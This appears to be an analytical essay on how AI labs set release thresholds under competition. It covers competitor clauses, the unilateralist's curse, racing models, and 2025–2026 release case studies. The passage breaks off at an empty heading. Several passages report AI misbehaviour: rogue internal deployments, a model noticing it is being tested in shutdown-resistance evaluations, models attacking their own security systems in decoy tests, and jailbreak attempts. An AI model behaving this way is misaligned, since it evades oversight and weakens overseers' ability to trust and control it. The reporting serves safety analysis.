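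Overestimating a rival's capability and underestimating its safeguards both lead a lab to conclude that it can weaken its own safeguards, which would save it money. Williams and colleagues expect competitive pressure to reinforce such biases. Having more rivals makes the problem worse, because one careless rival can be enough to trigger a competitor clause. Suppose a lab assesses six rivals, none of which has a comparable and less protected model. If it has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, it has a 26% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one justifies weaker safeguards.

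### Evidence from outside the lab

When a rival releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain in these reports why their results, which often seem strong, show that a model is safe. It also argues that the companies fail to bring out their models' full abilities in testing, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much they have missed. A system card may therefore understate a model's dangerous abilities, even when the rival's marketing overstates its general ones.

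In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with their internal safety evaluations. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally less resistant than its own o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's trained safeguards. In one scenario, however, the automated grader had made mistakes, and Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for them. A lab relying on the raw scores alone would have underestimated its rival's safeguards there.

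The two companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to run the tests. The results therefore compare how the models themselves behave, but a competitor clause concerns all of a rival's protections. In one set of tests, OpenAI reused prompts that testers had developed against specific models, so it could have missed weaknesses that only Claude has. OpenAI warned that the results were not exact comparisons or estimates of how likely the behaviour was in the real world. The results were also partly out of date when OpenAI published them on 27 August, because it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month.

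Government institutes are more independent, but their results also need careful reading. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed US models, they switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. An attacker may be able to get far less from the public versions of those models.

None of these tests covers models that a rival has not released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. For a competitor, this news could raise or lower *q*. A rival with a finished model could release it within weeks, but it may also hold the model back, because many employees doubt that these models can be released safely.

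Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust.

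A lab can learn about the industry's risks from METR's report, but not much about a particular rival. METR gave each company its findings in a private report, let companies redact or anonymise their information, and allowed them to withdraw without public notice. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they removed much of the information that a competitor clause would require.

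Some labs have begun to publish more themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki admitting that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan, publishing Anthropic's figures in return, noted that labs rarely share such data. But a rival learns nothing about safeguards from these figures.

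Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other labs did the same, evaluators could confirm that a safeguard exists and works, without revealing its details to competitors.

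### What a mistake about a rival costs

Wrongly counting on a rival is still the worse mistake when the lab is only partly wrong. For example, the costs might be 1,000 and 10 as before, with no positional cost and a rival's model that would replace 90% of the harm and none of the benefit. A lab that believes *q* is 0.9 puts the cost of false release at 190 and sets its threshold at 5.0%. If *q* is actually 0.2, the cost is 820 and the threshold should be 1.2%.

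Suppose the lab's tests leave a 3% probability that its model is unsafe. The lab releases the model, with an expected loss of 0.03 × 820, or 24.6. The expected loss from withholding it would have been 0.97 × 10, or 9.7, so the mistake adds 14.9. A lab that makes the opposite mistake, believing 0.2 when the truth is 0.9, withholds the model, with an expected loss of 9.7. The expected loss from releasing it would have been 5.7, so this mistake adds only 4.0.

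The same asymmetry appears across many models. In the danger-score example with a 20% prior, the lab that wrongly believes the value is 0.9 uses a cutoff of 0.22 instead of −0.51 and releases 3.8% of unsafe models instead of 0.6%. Its expected loss per model, counting one false withholding as 1, rises from 0.65 to 0.95, which is more than the 0.80 it would lose by never releasing anything. The opposite mistake raises the expected loss from 0.47 to 0.58.

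A lab that finds probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 equally plausible should average them, which gives a threshold of 1.9%, rather than average the two corresponding thresholds, which would give 3.1%.

### What better information about a rival is worth

Learning more about a rival helps only if it could change the lab's decision. With the same costs, the threshold is 9.1% if the rival's model is certain to be available and 0.99% if it is certain not to be. A lab should release a model below 0.99% and withhold one above 9.1%, whatever it learns about the rival. In the danger-score example, 36% of models fall between these limits.

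The value of learning for certain whether the rival's model will be available is the expected cost of the best decision now, minus the average cost of the best decision after finding out:

$$\begin{aligned} V ={}& \min\{p(1-qh)C_{FR},\ (1-p)C_{FW}\} \\ & - q\,\min\{p(1-h)C_{FR},\ (1-p)C_{FW}\} \\ & - (1-q)\,\min\{p\,C_{FR},\ (1-p)C_{FW}\} \end{aligned}$$

Suppose the lab's model has a 3% probability of being unsafe and the rival's model has an even chance of being available. The release threshold is 1.8%, so the lab withholds its model, with an expected loss of 9.7 units. If the lab could find out whether the rival's model is available, it would release in half of the cases, with an expected loss of 3, and withhold in the other half, with an expected loss of 9.7. The average is 6.35, so the information reduces the expected loss by 3.35 units, about a third of the loss from withholding a safe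 model.

Real checks are less reliable, and their value falls quickly:

| How often the check is right | *q* after a positive result | Decision after a positive result | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 | Withhold | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | Release | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.9 | Release | 2.00 |
| 100% | 1.0 | Release | 3.35 |

A check that is right less than about 75% of the time can't change the lab's decision to withhold its model. Bias can have the same effect. Suppose a check always detects a comparable, less protected rival model when there is one, but also gives a false positive in a third of the cases where there is none. A positive result then raises *q* only to 0.75, which is just too low to justify release. A lab inclined to see careless rivals can therefore spend a lot on investigating them without learning anything that should change its decision.

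In the danger-score example, perfect information about a rival with an even chance of release cuts the expected loss, averaged over all models, from 0.61 to 0.53 false withholdings. A better test of the lab's own model, on which unsafe models score 3 on average instead of 2, cuts the loss to 0.31 without any new information about the rival. A lab with a limited budget should therefore usually improve its own tests first. Open-weight rivals may be an exception, because a lab can download and test their models, and several labs can use the results of one government institute.

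## What happens when every lab applies such a rule

So far, *q*, the probability that a comparable and less protected model is available, has been a fact about the world for a lab to estimate. But each lab's releases affect the *q* that other labs face, so if all labs set their thresholds by *q*, then *q* depends on those thresholds. A decision that is sound for one lab can then do harm when five labs make it, even if the labs aren't competing for anything and care only about the common good.

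### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs have developed the same unsafe technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it for release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases it is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5 = 22.6\%$$

To hold that chance to 5%, each lab would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everyone, because the most optimistic of them then decides for all. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected little harm, did so in 1859, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

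Actors can correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each should ask what it would believe if all the others had decided against acting, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act whenever it estimates the value of acting to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four, where 1 is the size of the typical error in an estimate.

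In the danger-score example, a rival's decision to withhold a model is evidence that the technology is unsafe. A lab with a 5% cap withholds 95% of unsafe models and 36% of safe ones, so it is 2.6 times as likely to withhold if the technology is unsafe as if it is safe. Suppose a lab's own tests leave a 1% probability that the technology is unsafe, and the lab then learns that four others independently tested the same technology and withheld it. It should raise its estimate to about 33%.

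### Why more rivals can call for more caution

Under the marginal-risk argument, a less protected rival is a reason to loosen the threshold, whereas the unilateralist's curse makes additional rivals a reason to tighten it. The marginal-risk argument applies once a rival has released its model, because a second release may then add little risk. The curse applies before anyone has released, when a lab's decision matters only if every other lab withholds.

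Suppose one release causes all the harm and brings all the benefit, so that both substitution shares are 100%. The chance that some rival will release then reduces both costs of error, and their ratio stays the same. What remains is the evidence in the rivals' restraint. If *N* labs use the same test, each with a false release rate *f* and a false withholding rate *w*, a lab should release only if

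$$\text{prior odds} \times \Lambda(x) \times \left(\frac{1-f}{w}\right)^{N-1} < \frac{C_{FW}}{C_{FR}}$$

Any useful test withholds unsafe models more often than safe ones, so the extra factor is greater than 1 and grows with the number of labs. With costs of 100 to 1 and a 20% prior, the best common cutoff falls from −0.61 for one lab to −0.97 for five:

| | One lab, cutoff −0.61 | Five labs, cutoff −0.61 | Five labs, cutoff −0.97 |
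|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone releases an unsafe technology | 0.45% | 2.2% | 0.74% |
| Chance that all withhold a safe one | 73% | 21% | 40% |
| Expected loss, in false withholdings | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The extra caution leads each lab to withhold more safe technology than before. The public loses less than this suggests, because it gets the benefit if even one of the five labs releases the technology.

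All this depends on the labs making independent errors. If they all use the same test prompts and make the same mistakes, five labs are no more likely to release an unsafe technology than one, and a lab learns nothing new from the fact that a rival hasn't released. It also learns nothing if the rival has no model to release. The reasoning also assumes that one release causes all the harm, which isn't true of accidents, because they increase with the number of users.

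The marginal-risk argument works only if a rival is nearly certain to release a model that would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit from the lab's own model. A lab that merely expects a rival to release one should consider why the rival hasn't yet.

Labs could do better still by pooling their judgements. If five labs with 5% caps decided by majority vote, they would release 0.12% of unsafe technologies, compared with 5% for one lab alone, and withhold 25% of safe ones, compared with 36%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest such votes, although competing companies would face the antitrust problem. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any one actor can spoil a joint effort. If each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a joint pause unnecessary, and any of them can end it, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

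The unilateralist's curse matters less when others can catch the mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should send it on for further tests, because those tests exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse can occasionally help by offsetting excessive pessimism. This may apply when a lab keeps a strict threshold only because it fears blame.

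### Races in which safety costs speed

Labs also compete for customers and influence, which gives them a reason to take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

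The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. *Enmity*, written *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the safety level. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

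$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own caution prevents fewer disasters and it has less reason to be careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. If μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions. If μ is 10, skill matters far more than risk-taking.

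| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except in a race where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

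Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Labs that publish measures of capability such as perplexity may therefore be giving one another the wrong kind of information. In the two-lab restraint game, it helped to know whether the rival was waiting. The model by Armstrong and colleagues excludes this because its teams cannot make their caution depend on anyone else's. It does favor openness in one case. If enmity is low and skill matters little, a race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

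### How a shared catastrophe can drop out

One might expect a large enough danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, argues that it need not. Two players each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other. The technology is worth *V* if it works, which it does with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. If it fails, both players lose *D*. If it works, the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs for the leader and the follower are

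$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A player prefers to lead if *L* is larger than *F*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other, and the condition for deploying first becomes

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The cost of a catastrophe can drop out of the decision to deploy first, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Suppose deployment costs 10, the technology is 90% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. Each player then wants to deploy first if the technology is worth more than 11, whether a catastrophe would cost 1,000 or 10,000. But counting the expected cost of a catastrophe, the leader breaks even only if the technology is worth 122 in the first case and 1,122 in the second. Tan calls the range between 11 and the break-even value the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect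 to lose by it. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

In the terms used earlier, Tan assumes that *q* and *h* are both 1. The rival is certain to deploy if the player waits, and its technology is exactly as dangerous, so a player's own deployment adds no harm. We can relax both assumptions. Let the rival deploy with probability *q*, let its technology be safe with probability $\pi_r$, and suppose nobody loses or gains anything if neither player deploys. If the follower still gets no share of the prize, the condition becomes

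$$V > \frac{I + D\left[(1-\pi) - q(1-\pi_r)\right]}{\pi}$$

The catastrophe now matters unless the two terms in square brackets happen to be equal:

| If the player waits, the rival is | Value needed to deploy, *D* = 1,000 | Value needed, *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to deploy, equally safe | 11 | 11 |
| 90% likely to deploy, equally safe | 22 | 122 |
| 50% likely to deploy, equally safe | 67 | 567 |
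| Certain not to deploy | 122 | 1,122 |
| Certain to deploy, but 95% safe | 67 | 567 |
| Certain to deploy, and only 85% safe | Any | Any |

The catastrophe affects the decision again if there is even a 10% chance that the rival will wait, or if the rival will certainly deploy but will first spend another six months on safety. Tan derives the case in which the rival will not deploy and uses it to explain nuclear deterrence: a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant it is to strike.

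The last row also has a counterpart in the paper. A player who thinks its rival is less safe has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as the potential catastrophe gets larger. Both labs can believe this about each other, though at most one can be right. If they do, a serious accident that convinces everyone of the danger could speed up the race.

Tan's game ends at the first deployment, so it also leaves out the danger from a second, which can be almost as large as the danger from the first when the risk is loss of control. The cancellation effect is therefore a warning specifically about races in which rivals are certain to act and one failure would ruin everyone.

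Tan proposes changing the payoffs in such races. Counting both players' losses, deployment in the example is worthwhile only if the technology is worth at least 233. A regulator could get the players to apply that threshold by making the leader liable for 2*D*, or by guaranteeing the follower 48% of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, rather than for causing a catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect it afterward.

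### Races in which restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result from a model with a similar shared catastrophe. Two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thought in most tasks, receives *A*, and the second receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

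When the rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, but it also brings the cost on both. Restraint is stable if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) < c$$

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 25%, acceleration is worth 20 before costs. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so neither wants to accelerate first.

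If the rival is already accelerating, however, the country suffers *c* either way, so joining in gains it 20 however large *c* is. This is Tan's cancellation effect again. Tan explains the difference in much the same way, saying that Abraham and colleagues ask whether a race will begin, while Tan asks what happens once it has. A great danger can therefore keep two rivals from starting a race, but once both are racing, it gives neither a reason to stop first.

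Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Each round without it pays *C* to a country if both keep to the normal pace, and *F* to one that accelerates alone. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < C-F$$

In the example with *c* at 10, the expression in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace has to yield only 1.1 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 10 more. Restraint in that example therefore gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. For AI labs, the interim reward for caution might be customers' trust, but faster releases also bring revenue, so *C* may well be smaller than *F*.

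The model assumes that the two countries are identical and have the same view of the danger, which is a strong assumption for real rivals. Still, other work supports the conclusion that racing isn't always the best response to restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe competition for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, much like the assurance game between two labs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

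### When the choice is how long to wait

In the race models, release is mostly a yes-or-no decision. *The Oracle's Gambit*, the July 2026 paper on early access, instead examines how long a lab should restrict a new model to defenders. In its three-player game, the lab moves first by announcing a release window. A defender then tries to patch software flaws while an attacker tries to exploit the same ones. Each attempts one step per weekly round, and a better model makes most steps more likely to succeed.

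The attacker has only to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The paper's success rates imply the following average times for a single flaw when Anthropic's Mythos Preview replaces Claude Opus 4.6:

| Who has the new model | Weeks until a working exploit | Weeks until a shipped patch |
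|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everybody | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When everyone gets a new model, attackers and defenders both speed up, but attackers gain more. Giving it only to defenders lets them patch vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Across the five models in the study, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides got each new model, while the defender's total losses hardly changed.

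The lab weighs the defender's gain against a cost for each week of delay. Lacking public data on this cost, the paper tested a range of values and chose one-twentieth of the damage from a week of unrestricted exploitation. With two contested flaws, the best early-access window was 24 weeks, which reduced attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of simulations, depending on which model replaced which.

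The success rates are estimates by GPT-5.1, which played five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, it turned benchmark results into a probability for every step. The simulations varied these probabilities by as much as the five sets of estimates differed. Because one model played all five roles, the estimates may share its mistakes, so the 80 to 95% range probably understates the uncertainty. Somewhat different success rates would change the 24-week figure but not the argument about the attacker's shorter path.

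The paper leaves competition between labs to future work, but the unilateralist's curse suggests that it might shorten the window. With one flaw, the middle 80% of simulations put the best window between 9 and 15 weeks, with a median of 12. Suppose five labs finish equally capable models at the same time, and their estimates of the best window vary by that much. Attackers need only one public release to catch up, so the lab with the shortest estimate sets the window for all five. Defenders would typically get about 9 weeks instead of 12.

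### The first lab to drop its filters

Competitor clauses connect the labs more directly, because one lab's safeguards give another a reason to change its own. In the earlier example, filters cost 10 units and reduce the probability that a model is unsafe from 6% to 0.8%. Here, five labs sell models so similar that the same attack works on every unfiltered one. The first unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm, and each further one adds 100.

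If all five labs use filters, the expected harm is 11.2 and the filters cost 50, for a total of 61.2. If one lab then drops its filters, the expected harm rises to 63.2. Each of the other four calculates that its own filters now prevent only 5.2 units of harm at a cost of 10, so all four drop them too, and the expected harm rises to 84.

Each of the four followers made the right choice by the cost formula, yet the result is worse than when all five labs had filters. It also lasts, because no lab has a reason to restore its filters alone. If the first lab did so, its four rivals would still have none, and its filters would prevent only 5.2 units.

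A legal floor that requires all five labs to use filters would restore the total of 61.2. But if the floor does not cover the careless lab, perhaps because that lab is in another country, the expected harm is 63.2 and the other labs' filters cost 40, for a total of 103.2, compared with 84 if no lab uses filters. On these numbers, a partial floor is worth having only for someone who cares more about the harm than about the cost of filters, or who expects the floor to lead the last lab to use filters too.

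### Competitor clauses over several rounds

The filters in that example are either on or off, while real safeguards can weaken by degrees. Suppose five labs' safeguards initially stop 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% of dangerous requests. In each round, every lab looks at its weakest rival and may lower its own safeguards, either to match that rival or to stay 5 points above it. No lab raises its safeguards voluntarily. The table gives the average share of dangerous requests that the five labs stop:

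| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the weakest rival | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match, but underestimate rivals by 10 points | 70% | 42% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Stay 5 points above the weakest | 70% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Stay 5 points above, but underestimate by 10 | 70% | 46% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Any of these, with a floor of 60% for all labs | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

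If the labs judge one another correctly, standards fall once and then stop near the level of the weakest lab. Williams and colleagues call this sudden fall a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. A promise to stay slightly above the weakest lab hardly changes the result.

If labs underestimate their rivals, the fall continues instead of happening only once. A lab that means to stay 5 points above a rival but underestimates it by 10 ends up 5 points below it. The rival now faces a weaker competitor, makes the same mistake, and drops below it in turn. The fall continues whenever the typical underestimate is larger than the promised margin, and labs have commercial reasons to underestimate one another.

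OpenAI's clause also forbids any meaningful increase in overall risk. That could stop the decline, but reliably only if OpenAI compared the risk with a fixed starting point. If it compared the risk with the previous round instead, each 5-point step might look too small to matter.

The same is true of a rule that lets each lab add a "small" risk with every release. Suppose existing models carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each new release may add 0.05 percentage points. After five labs have each made five releases, the yearly chance is 2.25%, although each lab has added only 0.25 points. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. They expect a gradual increase to provoke less immediate public opposition than a sudden collapse of standards.

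If the rule instead caps total risk at 1.5%, the labs use up the remaining half a percentage point in two rounds. After that, no lab may release a model that adds risk. Unless someone divides the half point in advance, each lab has a reason to release before the others use it up, so the cap itself could start a race.

Dividing the shared cap also gives each lab a release threshold. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier fixed-limit example, an allowance of 0.05 points per release corresponds to a threshold of a 5% probability that the model is unsafe. For the half point to last five rounds, five labs would each need a threshold of 2%, and ten labs would each need 1%. Under a shared cap, as under the unilateralist's curse, more rivals mean a stricter threshold for each lab.

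A lab could make room for a new model by withdrawing an old one, unless it had published the old model's weights.

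## How release decisions were made in 2025 and 2026

Real release decisions are a rough test of these theories. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained why they released, restricted or shelved particular models. The questions in each case are who had the burden of proof, what evidence changed the outcome, what was lost by waiting, and whether the lab cited competitors as a reason.

### Claude Opus 4

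In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards before it had settled whether the model needed them. Anthropic was concerned that Opus 4 might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy at the time required these safeguards unless it could show that a model was below the threshold for them, and it couldn't show this for Opus 4.

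A lab that can add safeguards doesn't always need to know how dangerous its model is. Suppose a model past a capability threshold is certain to be unsafe without filters but has only a 2% chance of being unsafe with them. With a release threshold of 0.99%, the lab may release the model without filters only if the chance that it is past the capability threshold is below 0.99%. With filters, that limit rises to 49.5%. If the chance is between those figures, the lab can release the model with filters without determining whether it is past the capability threshold.

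In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic said it was still highly uncertain whether the models it kept under level 3 safeguards could give that kind of help with weapons.

The main cost in this case was running the safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content in real time, and it has to vet users who need an exemption. It also pays up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that works across many questions, and more than 100 hackers a month have been active in its bounty programme. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to make them cheaper.

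The burden of proof was lighter than the policy's wording suggests, because Anthropic could change the standard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The timing doesn't prove that the launch prompted the change. Some evidence also came too late to affect the release decision. In October, five months after the release, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, which it judged to be very low but not completely negligible.

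In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. A similar doubt about weapons had been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, but this time Anthropic relied on its own judgement that the model had not crossed the threshold. It published a report on sabotage risk as a precaution.

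### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to improve their cyber-defences. Anthropic said the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The news article *Mythical monster* lists Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing. Google was also a partner, so Anthropic gave a direct competitor access to its most dangerous cyber model while withholding it from the public.

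On some tests, Anthropic's lead lasted less than a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, did slightly better than Mythos Preview on UK AISI's hardest cyber tasks but much worse on CAISI's test of exploiting flaws in Chrome. A lab that followed the substitution argument might have taken GPT-5.5 as a reason to make Mythos Preview available to everyone.

Anthropic instead widened access in June with a new model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It released Fable 5 for general use, with additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The public therefore got the model without its full cyber abilities, about two months after a rival had matched Mythos Preview on some tests. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release, according to Axios'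 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic ignored its competitors. The substitution argument applies only if a rival has weaker safeguards, and OpenAI had also been strengthening its protections against cyber misuse since February, so GPT-5.5 may not have justified a looser threshold. Anthropic also did not publish how much the restriction cost it in lost sales. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, so it could probably afford to wait more easily than most companies.

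Although access to Mythos Preview was restricted, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use it without restrictions, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. A lab that calculates how much harm restricted access prevents should include some chance of such leaks.

Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This happened most often in the tests most relevant to loss of control, such as those on whether the model would resist a shutdown, so good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

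### Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab slowing down over safety. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyber if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
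| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Judged Astra to be Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |

At first, OpenAI slowed its work before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. The evaluations behind its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) were only a few days old. OpenAI applied the same principle to its new monitoring system. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

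OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. It is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI said in its September statement that it paused training after the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model, to secure the training systems.

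By 1 September, there was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

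The evidence for the safeguards was more limited. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed to refuse about a fifth as many. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would still have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and stricter rules for high-risk accounts. The statement didn't include the figure most relevant to misuse, the success rate of attacks against all these layers together.

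OpenAI also built decoy tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A model that misbehaved as often as Sol would have only a 0.03% chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes would be enough to rule out that rate of misbehaviour. Ruling out rarer misbehaviour takes many more tests. At 95% confidence, no attempts in 20 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and no attempts in 300 with a rate of up to 1%. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how many tests it ran.

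OpenAI's standard for release was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It stated no numerical threshold, such as a maximum acceptable probability of harm, and it decided for itself whether the standard was met. Another lab with the same test results could have reached the opposite conclusion without contradicting any figure that OpenAI published.

#### What the slowdown cost

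Monitoring is the only safeguard for which OpenAI estimated the computing overhead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models accounted for 40% of the computing power used to run all models, monitoring would add 8% to the total. The overhead also varied substantially between tasks.

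OpenAI had previously reduced this cost by monitoring less. Constantin writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In the formula, OpenAI's estimate of the danger was too low. A stricter release threshold would not have helped, because the model had not been released.

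OpenAI said only that its other security work came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also warned that its safety checks could interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive work, and it initially offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. A hospital security team that has to wait for access is harmed by false withholding even though the model is officially available.

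#### Whether competitors mattered

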